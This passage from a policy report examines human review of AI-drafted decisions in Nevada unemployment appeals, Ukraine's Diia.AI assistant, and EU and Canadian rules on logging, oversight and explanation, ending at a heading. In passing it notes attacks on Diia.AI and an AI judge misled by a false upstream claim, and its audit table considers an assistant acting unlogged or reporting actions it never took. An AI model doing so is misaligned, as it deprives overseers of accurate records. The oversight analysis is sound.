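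The comparison is limited because an unfair recommendation isn't the same as an incorrect one. The generic models predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones (about 91–92% against 85%), so participants who wanted to earn more had some reason to follow them. The applicants were also rows in a table, whereas a Nevada referee has heard the claimant speak. The follow-up interviews with 13 participants may be more relevant to Nevada. Participants put the company's interests first when they conflicted with fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A referee whose agency wants faster decisions might feel similarly inclined to put the agency first.

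#### Stronger deference in a hiring experiment

People relied on the AI far more in a 2025 University of Washington experiment, which HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes. The 528 participants picked three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and names and affiliations signalled race. Participants chose once without AI and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, they chose candidates of different races at about the same rate. With severely biased recommendations, they followed the AI's preferences up to 90% of the time.

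The two experiments' results, 55% and 90%, are too far apart for either to be used as the value of *d* for Nevada. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. To learn how its own reviewers behave, an agency will have to test them on its own cases.

### Why referees might do better than these reviewers

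DETR can reasonably argue that its referees are in a stronger position than most people in these experiments. They specialise in unemployment law and, as Stanfield put it, "They participated in that hearing, so they know what they're looking for." Caddy's supervisors, by contrast, see only what an adviser typed. According to DETR's award entry, referees also have full authority and accountability for the final decision, so no rule requires them to defer to the draft.

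Consistency is another argument for the tool. Two people with the same facts ought to get the same answer, but they may not if their referees know different parts of the law. In Stanfield's example, the tool finds a provision that the referee has never come across, and the referee then verifies it. This could make the ruling fairer for a claimant whose referee would otherwise have missed the provision.

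But consistent rulings can still be wrong. If ten referees each occasionally misread a different rule, their errors are scattered and other referees may notice them, whereas a tool that misses a certain type of document will miss it in every appeal that contains one. To test whether the drafts help, DETR could give the same closed appeals to several referees, some with a draft and some without, and compare their rulings with one another and with a panel's answer. If the drafts led referees to the same mistake, the referees would agree more with one another and less with the panel.

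A referee's formal authority to reject a draft also counts for less if using it is awkward. In *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll argues that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts becomes "the bottleneck" in a process built for speed. He offers no evidence from inside DETR, but the planned procedure does make disagreeing harder than signing. Signing ends the matter, while disagreeing means rewriting the ruling and triggering an investigation. Investigating disagreements helps improve the tool, but it will not find errors in drafts the referee approved.

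### Ways to make the review real

#### Deciding before seeing the draft

The remedy with the best experimental support is to have people reach their own decision before they see the AI's advice. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance on that advice. The approach would suit Nevada well because the referee has just heard the case. Before opening the draft, the referee could record the outcome and the two or three findings of fact that decided it, which might take five minutes.

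Comparing the referee's first decision with the tool's draft would then show which appeals need more attention. Suppose each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated. With only two possible outcomes, they would disagree in 18% of appeals, and the referee could spend extra time on those. Both would be wrong in only 1% of appeals, though the real figure would be higher because a confusing case is likely to cause errors in both.

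This wouldn't catch every error. A referee might have the right outcome in mind and still sign a draft that cites the wrong law, so the citations need checking separately. People can also become attached to their first answer, so a referee who had missed a relevant statute might dismiss a draft that cites it.

#### Planted errors

An agency can measure *d* directly by slipping drafts with known faults into the referees' work and counting how many they catch. Airport security software does something similar by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans. Good faults for Nevada to plant would be the ones DETR found in testing, a wrong statute and a missing document. Faults that are easier to spot, such as a ruling about the wrong person, would make referees seem better at catching errors than they are.

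If referees caught 70 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate would probably be between 60% and 78%, which is precise enough to tell a working review from a nominal one. The test should also include correct drafts, to measure how many the referees wrongly change. It has to run on closed appeals, or the software has to block the planted rulings, so that no claimant receives one. The agency should tell referees that it runs these tests, though not necessarily when, because secretly testing staff would be hard to defend and knowing about the tests may keep referees alert.

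A good test result wouldn't hold indefinitely. Referees who saw one error in every ten drafts during the test may pay less attention once the tool improves and they go weeks without seeing one.

#### Override statistics

Counting how often referees change a draft takes little work if the log keeps both versions. A low rate of changes is hard to interpret unless the agency also has an independent estimate of how many drafts are wrong. If 10% are wrong and referees change the outcome in 2% of appeals, at least 8% of the signed rulings must be wrong, even if every change corrected an error. A referee who signed 300 such drafts without changing any would have signed about 30 wrong ones.

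A high rate proves less, because referees who changed 10% of outcomes might have found all the errors or might have reversed the wrong cases. Breaking the figures down by direction would help. If referees often turned drafted approvals into denials and almost never did the opposite, DETR would want to know why.

#### A minimum review time

The software could refuse a signature until the draft had been open for, say, ten minutes. This would rule out the worst abuses. Driscoll mentions lawsuits against American health insurers alleging that doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial. A ten-minute minimum would also have ruled out the three to five minutes that Stanfield described in 2025.

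A minimum review time wouldn't ensure that referees pay attention, because a busy referee could open a draft and do something else. A single minimum would also be too long for a simple case and far too short for a five-hour hearing. Review time would be more useful for flagging rulings than for blocking signatures. If a referee signs a ruling after three minutes and the hearing transcript is 40,000 words long, that is a good reason to recheck it.

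#### Better evidence in the draft

Explanations alone may not help. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A paragraph of confident legal reasoning is probably too hard to check. A draft would probably be easy enough to check if it linked each finding to a line in the transcript and listed every document in the file, noting whether the ruling used it. The list would show that the ruling had skipped a doctor's note, which a reader couldn't tell from the ruling alone.

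An agency that went further and had referees check only the doubtful parts would need a way to identify those parts. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) assessed about 7,000 automated checks on 200 applications and found that 76% needed no human intervention. Those checks were either correct or wrong in an obvious way, such as a misplaced digit, and the researchers sorted them after establishing which were right. A referee looking at a new draft doesn't have that information, so an agency could save that much work only if it sorted perfectly.

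#### A second AI as reviewer

A second AI could read the whole file every time, but it may be swayed by the first one's conclusions too. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening step could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence itself. Suppressing the influence of such claims also removed some helpful corrections. Human reviewers face the same trade-off between catching errors and spoiling good drafts. If DETR added a second model, it would be safer to have it decide from the hearing record before it saw the first model's ruling, as with the referees.

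#### Some appeals without the tool

Even with these remedies, DETR would not know whether claimants are better off than before. To find out, it could randomly choose a small share of appeals, perhaps one in twenty, for referees to decide entirely without the tool. An independent panel could then check a sample of rulings from both groups for errors, without knowing which were made with the tool. With 300 rulings from each group, the panel could reliably detect a difference between error rates of 5% and 12%, but not between 5% and 6%. Deciding some appeals without the tool would also keep referees in practice at writing rulings themselves, which they will need to do whenever the tool is unavailable or the law has just changed.

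## Diia.AI in Ukraine and assistants that issue documents

Diia.AI, an assistant in Ukraine, issues official documents in a chat. In its descriptions of the assistant, the government mentions no official who approves each document, whereas in Nevada a ruling takes effect only after a referee signs it. Diia is the government's portal and mobile app for digital documents and services, with more than 20 million users. The Ministry of Digital Transformation opened the assistant for public testing on the portal in September 2025, and it issues income certificates there. A version for the app followed on 14 May 2026. It issues residence extracts for adults and children and accepts payment of traffic fines, according to the ministry's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026).

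### From a message to a certificate

Digital State UA's *Diia.AI*, an article about the software company Kitsoft's work on the assistant, describes how a user requests an income certificate. The user logs in, consents to using the assistant and types "I need an income certificate." Software removes the personal data from the message and passes the rest to the LLM, a version of Google's Gemini that runs in Google's cloud. The model identifies the request and chooses a service.

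The available services are described in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for telling an LLM what other software it can call. Each description gives the values a service needs and the result it returns. The model's choice of service goes to Liquio, the platform that already ran the portal's services. The portal's software then fetches the user's data from the state register, generates the certificate, and sends it to the user's Diia account and email address.

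| Step | LLM | Fixed software |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | No part | Logs him in and asks for consent |
| Privacy | No part | Removes or masks personal data |
| Choice of service | Interprets the message and picks a service | Supplies the list of services |
| Register call | No part | Fetches the data and generates the certificate |
| Reply | Writes the text | Puts his personal details back in |

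How much the user confirms depends on the service. For a residence extract, the user picks the person it concerns, and Dovhaniuk reports in *Diia” launched its own AI agent in the application* that parents tick the children they want extracts for. For a fine, the driver reviews the details, clicks a pay button and gets a receipt in the chat, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation has explained how to obtain certificates*. The descriptions of the income certificate include no such step, so the request itself seems to count as approval.

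The assistant has since gained a service that involves a private company. In 24 Канал's *Від цифрової до агентивної держави* (2026), Roman Kyslyi, Ukraine's chief AI officer, explains how it provides credit reports. The assistant checks whether the user can still have a free report this year, sends their verified tax number to the Ukrainian Bureau of Credit Histories, and returns the report as a PDF. The user doesn't type the number, so a typo can't retrieve someone else's report. The LLM presumably doesn't supply it either, since the system masks personal data before passing the request to the model. If so, misinterpreted requests or deliberate manipulation of the LLM couldn't change whose report the assistant retrieves.

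### Why a wrong sentence does less harm here

The income certificate consists of data from the state register under a qualified electronic seal, according to *Від свідоцтва до довідки про доходи*, a leaflet from the regional tax office ДПС у Тернопільській області. The seal lets a bank check who issued the certificate and whether anyone has changed it. If the LLM writes in the chat that the man earned 210,000 hryvnias when the register shows 120,000, the certificate still shows 120,000. In Nevada, where the LLM drafts the ruling, the same error would be in the official document until a referee noticed it.

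Some errors are still possible. The model could pick the wrong service, or enter the wrong year if the service asks for one, and the man would get a genuine certificate he couldn't use. If an employer reported his income wrongly, the sealed certificate would show the wrong figure.

The split also doesn't protect advice from errors. The LLM writes the assistant's answers to questions about more than 150 services. The ministry encourages people to give details, such as being a veteran who wants to start a business, so that the assistant can find suitable grants. If the assistant leaves out a grant, there is no register data to correct the omission. In the announcement of a talk (Ovcharenko, in *Houston, We Have a Hallucination*), the ministry's technical head for AI describes using retrieval and guardrails against misinformation, but other chatbots have the same defences.

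The portal version also seems to have mostly given advice. By March 2026, more than 200,000 people had used it to order just over 6,000 certificates, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026), so at most about 3% of users got one. Fines and residence extracts have probably raised that share in the app.

Oleksandr Bornyakov, the acting minister, said that a very large part of the requests to the assistant on the portal were attacks and that the team had to add another layer of protection, according to dev.ua's *People just sat there and attacked us*. A message filter will sometimes miss an attack, so the platform behind the LLM should also refuse any request for another person's record, even if the LLM sends it. Kyslyi's column mentions controls that block unauthorised requests but doesn't explain where in the system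 they are.

### What the assistant keeps and what the user can see

Diia.AI gives users a better record than Charlie gives Canadian taxpayers. The portal saves the full text of each conversation and lets the user return to it, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Just say your request* (2026). Users also keep the certificate or receipt and can follow a request's status in the app. They can rate each answer and leave a comment. The developers use this feedback to tune the assistant, according to OECD's *Diia.AI* (2026), an entry that Ukraine's own contact point submitted.

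All of this covers what the user saw. Digital State UA's account of the request path doesn't mention logs, so it doesn't show whether Diia.AI also stores which service the model chose, the values it sent and the model version.

If messages are masked, the log must also keep the masked version, because that is what the LLM receives. Suppose a mother asks for an extract for her daughter and gives the girl's date of birth. If the software removes the date, the model may be unable to tell that the daughter is a child. If the log held only the original message, the model would look careless for missing a fact that the masking had removed.

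Accounts of the masking also differ. Digital State UA describes complete removal of personal data, while Bornyakov and the ministry's later explanation describe codes that software turns back into names. If codes are used, someone who holds the key can link a stored request to a person, which would help an investigation but means that the stored requests aren't anonymous. The ministry asks people not to type card numbers, passport numbers or diagnoses into the chat, which suggests that it doesn't rely on the masking alone.

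Speech causes a similar problem. Since July 2026, portal users have been able to talk to the assistant, which replies aloud and in text. If the log holds only a transcript, nobody can tell later whether the user misspoke or the software transcribed the words incorrectly.

### Register logs as a second record

The assistant's own log can't reveal actions that it left out, but a register that answers its requests could hold a separate record of them. For income certificates, that register is outside the ministry's control. ДПС у Донецькій області's *Видача довідки про доходи* (2023), an official information card, lists the tax office as the provider of the certificate. The ministry's accounts of Diia.AI deal with the chat and don't describe how the registers log requests. If a register does log the time, the person concerned and the channel each request came through, an auditor could compare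 the two records, with results like these invented ones:

| Assistant's log | Register's log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One certificate ordered | One request from the assistant | The records agree |
| Nothing | One request from the assistant | The assistant acted without logging it |
| One certificate ordered | Nothing | The call failed, or the assistant reported something it hadn't done |
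| One certificate ordered | Two requests from the assistant | A retry after a delay, or an action nobody asked for |

Paying a fine twice does harm, unlike requesting a certificate twice. For fines, the bank's or payment company's records could serve the same purpose.

The comparison works only if the register records which channel each request came through. On the day the service opened, a quarter of all income certificates came through the chat, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *A global case study from Google* (2026), so most register requests would have had no matching conversation. The ministry must have some way to identify chat orders, since it calculated that share.

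Even a perfect register log wouldn't show what the user wanted. If the man had asked for his pension record and the LLM had ordered an income certificate, the register would show a valid request for an income certificate.

### Many users and no published error rate

The app version had a million users after a week, according to razomua.media's *Million in a Week* (2026), and 3 million after a month, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026). Neither report gives separate figures for documents, fines and questions.

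The number of documents the portal version has issued is uncertain. In May 2026, dev.ua reported Bornyakov as saying that it had issued more than 350,000 from over 6 million requests. But it had issued just over 6,000 in its first six months, to March, so the May figure would require more than 340,000 in about two months. In June, the ministry reported 2 million messages from more than 350,000 people. The 350,000 in May was therefore probably the number of users, though that doesn't explain the 6 million requests. A count from the software that generates the certificates would show how many were issued.

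There is no published error rate to set beside these figures. In May 2026, razomua.media wrote that the ministry had published neither the percentage of errors nor a way to appeal against the assistant's decisions. The ministry's July announcement of the voice feature and Kyslyi's September column don't include either. Drivers can contest a fine in the chat in some cases, such as when the car is registered to someone else, but this wouldn't help someone whose certificate was late or wrong because of the assistant.

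The ministry's figure of over 90% is for a different AI tool, which handles requests to Diia's support service. It is the share of requests that the tool closes without a person, and the tool may have answered some of those incorrectly.

### When the applicant confirms instead of an official

A driver who clicks "pay" confirms that she wants to pay the fine. She knows whether it was her car and she was in the city that day, so she may catch a mistake that an official would miss. But she probably can't tell whether the police applied the right rule, and her click doesn't make an unlawful fine lawful. An official who approves a decision is supposed to check that the law allows it, has the authority to refuse, and can be asked for reasons later.

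An applicant's request is enough to issue an income certificate. The certificate copies facts already in the register, so an official approving each one would have nothing to judge and would mostly add delay. A housing subsidy requires more than a request, because an applicant's confirmation that she wants it doesn't show that she qualifies.

The difference will matter more if the assistant takes on the tasks Bornyakov has mentioned, which include selling a car and registering an address, because these affect other people. A seller's confirmation doesn't show that the buyer agreed to the price, and a tenant's confirmation doesn't show that the owner of the flat knows about the registration.

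The log should tie the driver's click to the amount, date and details on her screen, just as it should tie an officer's approval to the letter. It would need to do the same for a spoken "yes".

### Australia's guidance and *The Agentic State*

Australia's addendum on agentic AI and *The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025) each offer a standard to compare Diia.AI with, although neither is about Ukraine. *The Agentic State* is a white paper from a government technology centre in Berlin, with proposals on topics ranging from services to procurement. Ukraine's ministry also uses the phrase "agentic state" for its own plans.

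| | Australia's addendum | *The Agentic State* | Diia.AI, as publicly described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Each agent's sequence of actions; audit material at each decision point | The reasoning behind every decision; live logs that users can see | Saved conversations; no account of the log behind them |
| Approval | A person approves sensitive actions in advance | People can contest or override high-risk decisions | The user picks a person or clicks "pay" |
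| Reversal | Automatic rollback and a kill switch | A register of agents, with the rollback history and kill switch of each | Some fines can be contested in the chat |
| Error rates | Testing and continuous monitoring | Published over time | None published |

The Digital Transformation Agency gives payments, entitlements and mass notifications as examples of sensitive actions that need advance approval. It isn't clear whether a driver's click would count as approval. The guidance refers to "authorised humans", which suggests officials, but it may be meant for payments that an agency makes, whereas a driver spends her own money. The rule on mass notifications seems to fit Diia.AI better. The app sends drivers notices of new fines without being asked, so one fault could send thousands of people a demand for money they don't owe. An official could approve the rule that triggers the notices and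 check a sample before each change goes live.

For less sensitive actions, the guidance allows live supervision or, at the loosest level, periodic audits and sample checks afterwards. Sample checks would suit income certificates well, since a reviewer could compare each sampled certificate with the request and the register.

Under the guidance, agencies should also be able to roll back what an agent does, but software can't recall a certificate that a bank has already relied on. Even a question about credit history could use up the user's free report for the year if the assistant mistook it for an order. Asking the user to confirm the order first would be easier than fixing the mistake afterwards.

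Ilves and colleagues want every decision to be traceable to the reasoning steps behind it, while the Digital Transformation Agency suggests an auditable record of the decision instead when the reasoning would reveal sensitive information. An LLM's stated reasoning is weak evidence of how it reached a result, and may repeat personal details. For Diia.AI, a log of the service chosen and the values sent would be more useful than a paragraph of reasoning. In its monitoring guidance, the Digital Transformation Agency also gives the example of an agent that must not delete audit logs, and tells agencies to monitor whether it stays within its permissions.

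Ilves and colleagues propose digital permissions, a more useful idea for family requests. Each permission would state who may act for whom, on which tasks and for how long. A mother's permission could cover only residence extracts for her two children, and the register could check it without relying on the LLM. They also want the law to make a person or institution responsible for every agent, so that someone who receives an incorrect certificate would know whom to complain to.

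The white paper is less definite about human review, asking when a person's approval becomes "an unnecessary overhead" and whether agencies should have to justify requiring it. The objection to human approval is reasonable for certificates that copy a register, but much weaker for another of the paper's examples, an agent that decides routine benefit claims with over 97% accuracy. At exactly 97%, the agent would get 3,000 of every 100,000 claims wrong, and the applicants' confirmations would do little to reveal these errors.

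## Legal duties to keep logs, involve a person and give reasons

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires AI systems that assess benefit claims to produce logs and allow human oversight, and it gives people a right to an explanation. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds about 97 federal institutions, requires a person to make the final decision when the likely impact is high. Both leave out many assistants that only give information, and neither sets a minimum for how many wrong drafts a human reviewer must catch.

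### When a benefits assistant is high-risk in the EU

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III, which AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) reproduces in an unofficial copy, lists the high-risk uses. They include evaluating, for a public authority, whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming those benefits. An assistant that drafts refusals of the housing supplement would almost certainly be high-risk, but a chatbot that tells every visitor the limit is 18 hours would not, because it doesn't evaluate anyone's eligibility.

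A chatbot that asks a woman for her hours and savings and then tells her she can't claim is harder to classify. In ordinary language, it has evaluated her eligibility, and she may never apply as a result. The agency could still argue that the chatbot only gives information, since she can apply anyway. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, so the supplier's instructions and marketing would matter as well as what the chatbot does.

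Article 6(3) exempts some systems whose uses are listed in Annex III. The system must not pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the decision. It must also do one of the following: carry out a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decisions without replacing human review, or prepare for an assessment. Software that sorts a claimant's attachments into bank statements and leases would probably be exempt. The exemption is more doubtful for software that summarizes the claimant's file, because an officer who relies on the summary may refuse the claim because it omits a doctor's note.

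The exemption never covers a system that profiles people by automatically processing their personal data to evaluate things such as their economic situation. Many tools that prepare benefit decisions come close to profiling.

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) interviewed people who work with high-risk AI and warned about this exemption, because systems that do simple or preparatory tasks can still affect people's rights if their results are inaccurate. Public benefits was one of the five areas in the study (van der Have, 2025, *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence*).

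The supplier decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption, but it must document its reasoning before the system goes into use and register the system in an EU database. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amends the AI Act, simplifies the registration but keeps both duties. National authorities can ask for the supplier's assessment, which would be a good starting point for anyone auditing a tool that its supplier calls preparatory.

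Some duties under Article 50 still apply to informational chatbots. Users must be told that they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious, and suppliers must mark generated text as artificial in a form that software can detect. For systems on the market before 2 August 2026, the marking duty began on 2 December 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Neither duty requires the agency to keep a copy of the chatbot's answers.

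### The postponement to December 2027

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the date for the uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

According to the preamble to the amending law, the original timetable ran into difficulties because technical standards were late, as were the national bodies that would supervise and assess compliance. The international logging standard was still unfinished that June. But the delay means an agency can use AI on benefit claims for another 16 months without having to meet the Act's logging and oversight duties.

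Some agencies may have longer, because the 2024 text gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply. If that allowance applies alongside the new start date, an office that launches an assistant in November 2027 could have almost three years to make it comply.

A claimant would probably have trouble relying on the right to an explanation in Article 86 before December 2027. The article is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify those systems are among those postponed.

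### What the EU logs have to show, and for how long

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, lists three purposes for the logs: identifying situations where the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the supplier monitor it after release, and helping the organisation using it monitor its operation.

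The three purposes that Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets for logging do not include settling one person's appeal. An office might record crashes, updates and monthly refusal rates and argue that it had served all three purposes, even if it couldn't show which savings figure the assistant used in a particular refusal. But Article 12 also requires traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose. If that purpose is to assess individual claims, it is hard to see how a log without the facts of each claim could be appropriate.

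The law lists specific log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The law does not similarly require a benefits log to name the approving officer.

The law requires both the provider and the deployer of a system to keep logs. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name, and the deployer uses it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* quotes the rule that providers must keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets a similar six-month minimum for deployers. Each has to keep only the logs under its control. If the supplier's cloud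 holds all the logs, the benefits office may have none to keep, so its contract should guarantee access to them.

Six months can be too short for a benefits dispute. If an office refuses a claim on 10 January and deletes the log on 11 July, a tribunal that hears the appeal in September won't have it. The office could not easily argue that six months was "appropriate" if its appeals often took nine. National rules on public records may also require longer. But data protection law is a reason to delete the log sooner, because it contains details of someone's finances. A sensible rule would be to keep the log until the appeal deadline has passed, and longer if there is an appeal.

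### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a person can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to oversee a high-risk system. The article also requires an agency to tell people when it uses such a system to make or help make decisions about them.

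These duties concern what overseers are able to do rather than how many errors they catch. A referee in Nevada's unemployment appeals knows the subject and has the authority to reject a draft, so an arrangement like Nevada's might satisfy much of Articles 14 and 26 even if referees missed half the wrong drafts. FRA similarly notes that many suppliers rely on human oversight to reduce risk, but that overseers may trust the output too much or fail to spot mistakes.

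Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output. Depending on the risk, it may be enough for someone to monitor the running system and be able to intervene. But for most remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The 2026 amendment relaxed a broader training duty in Article 4. Organisations that supply or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now have to take measures to support it. The amending law's preamble cites the burden on smaller businesses. The change seems unlikely to excuse a benefits office that assigns untrained staff to review refusals, because Article 26 has a separate training requirement for those reviewers.

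### SCHUFA and the merely formal human step

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are allowed only if the person explicitly consents, they are necessary for a contract, or a law authorises them and includes safeguards. Having an officer sign at the end may not be enough to avoid this restriction.

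The EU's Court of Justice made that argument harder to make in December 2023. A German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the borrower would have no way to get the score explained, because the bank couldn't explain it and the agency wouldn't have to.

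A drafted refusal that officers nearly always sign is much like that score. One difference is that SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, whereas the officer and the assistant belong to the same office, which can explain what both did. The court didn't say how long a reviewer must spend or how often they must disagree. De Cooman treats the difference between nominal and effective human control as one of four legal controversies the case bears on.

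The Dutch data protection authority gave more practical guidance in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), people who assess a case must consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm didn't use. An officer who sees only the assistant's draft couldn't do that. The officer would also need the claimant's file, and the log should show that they opened it.

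Timing can also help show that a review was nominal. If an officer signed 200 refusals in ten minutes, or one every three seconds, the office would find it very hard to argue that the officer had considered each claimant's circumstances. The refusals could still be lawful, since a national law may authorise automated benefit decisions, but the office would have to provide the required safeguards, which usually include a chance to be heard by a person.

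### What the claimant can ask to know

The GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check.

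The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so a complicated formula would not qualify. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result.

The company had also claimed trade secrecy. Rödl & Partner's *France*, a law firm's commentary, describes the ruling as balancing trade secrets against people's right to clear and full information. A company that claims secrecy has to give the disputed material to the regulator or the court, which decides how much the person may see. A supplier of a benefits assistant could therefore have to show a judge the assistant's instructions, even if the public never sees them.

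The court's suggestion suits benefits decisions. A claimant who reads "You would have qualified with savings below 10,000" knows which fact mattered and what to check. A list of the numbers inside an LLM would be accurate but useless to her, for the same reason as the formula.

If an officer makes a real decision with the assistant's help, the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions may not apply. The person affected can still ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision under Article 86 of the AI Act. This right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right.

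Someone whom a chatbot merely misinformed can't use Article 86, because no one has made a decision about her.

### Which Canadian assistants the directive covers

Canada's directive applies to systems that make or help make an administrative decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes a chatbot that recommends a course of action to officers, but not one that directs clients to government websites. The directive also covers pilots if their outputs affect real clients, but not tests on sample data.

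The guide also excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, because the agency's own statute exempts it from the directive. The directive therefore doesn't cover Charlie, the tax chatbot in the federal auditors' test, both because Charlie only gives information and because the agency runs it. Even if the agency gave Charlie the power to refuse tax benefits, the directive wouldn't be binding, though other law would apply and the agency could follow the directive voluntarily.

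The two schemes differ most on work that prepares a decision. The EU may exempt a tool that prepares an assessment, while Canada's guide explicitly covers a summary of client information that officers use to determine eligibility. This table shows how the housing office's possible uses would probably fare:

| Use | EU AI Act | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|
| Direct a visitor to the page on hours | Not high-risk | Outside |
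| Ask about her hours and savings, then tell her she can't claim | Arguably high-risk | Unclear, since no official has decided anything |
| Check that she filled in every box | Probably exempt | Outside |
| Summarise her file for an officer | Depends on its influence and on profiling | Inside |
| Draft a refusal for an officer | High-risk | Inside |
| Apply the regulation's fixed limits with ordinary code | Probably not an "AI system" | Outside if no judgement is needed |

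Under the last row, a rule engine could refuse thousands of claims by itself and fall outside both schemes, even if someone had coded the savings limit wrongly. The guide's reasoning is that such software doesn't replace anyone's judgement, and other administrative law still gives claimants rights. Adding an LLM to read the application forms could bring the whole system under both schemes, because the LLM has to interpret what people wrote.

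### Canada's four impact levels

A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that gives the system an impact level from I to IV. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets the duties for each level. In its 2023 version, the main ones work like this:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
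| Share of maximum score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Final decision | The system may make it | The system may make it | A person | A person |
| Explanation | General, published | Individual, with each denial | Individual, with each denial | Individual, with each denial |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's top official | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

At Levels III and IV, people must also take part at specific points before the final decision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the directive may apply to AI agents that delegate work or carry out transactions, because it covers any technology that assists or replaces human judgement.

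Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the scoring. There are 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. A department that gets at least 80% of the safeguard points can take 15% off its risk score:

impact score = 0.85 × risk score, if safeguards ≥ 80% of 77

Suppose the system that drafts housing refusals gets 90 risk points. That is 53% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III, so an officer has to make the final decision. If the department also gets 62 safeguard points, the system's risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which puts it at Level II and allows it to refuse claims without an officer.

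This affects systems with risk scores of roughly 51% to 59%. Since audit trails are among the safeguards the questionnaire covers, a good log could help a department do without a human decision-maker. That is defensible if the safeguards work well, but the points come from the department's own answers. Under the tool's instructions, staff also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer. On risk questions, a department that knows less about its system may therefore get a lower impact level.

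A benefits department with a score near the boundary should publish both the risk score and the deduction. The public could then see whether the department had avoided having a person make the final decision because the risk was low or because of the deduction.

### Canada's duties to document and explain

The directive requires departments to document the system's decisions and make the data it uses and generates traceable. It refers to other government rules for how long to keep the records, rather than setting its own minimum. Departments must also monitor outcomes on a schedule and publish information about whether the system works.

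The 2023 text has a stricter provision for software that belongs to a supplier. The department must receive every released version and keep it safe, and the government must be able to test it in an audit or court case. An investigator could then rerun an old decision on the version that made it. But companies that offer LLMs through the cloud generally don't hand over the models. A department that uses such a model may need an exception from the government's architecture review board, and would then have to depend on its logs.

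The Government of Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 24 June 2025 to improve transparency, testing, monitoring and senior officials' accountability, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) sets out a draft of the amendments that would require departments to document complaints, unexpected impacts and every time a person overrides the system, then use the findings to correct problems. The draft would also require the reviewers at Levels III and IV to check the system's recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness.

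The draft would also require fuller reasons. From Level II upwards, a client denied a benefit would be told the principal factors behind the system's output and how officers used it. The adopted wording may differ from the draft, since the current assessment tool cites different section numbers. The draft is still a useful model because it separates what the system did from what the officer did.

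### Whether an LLM's stated reasoning can serve as the reasons

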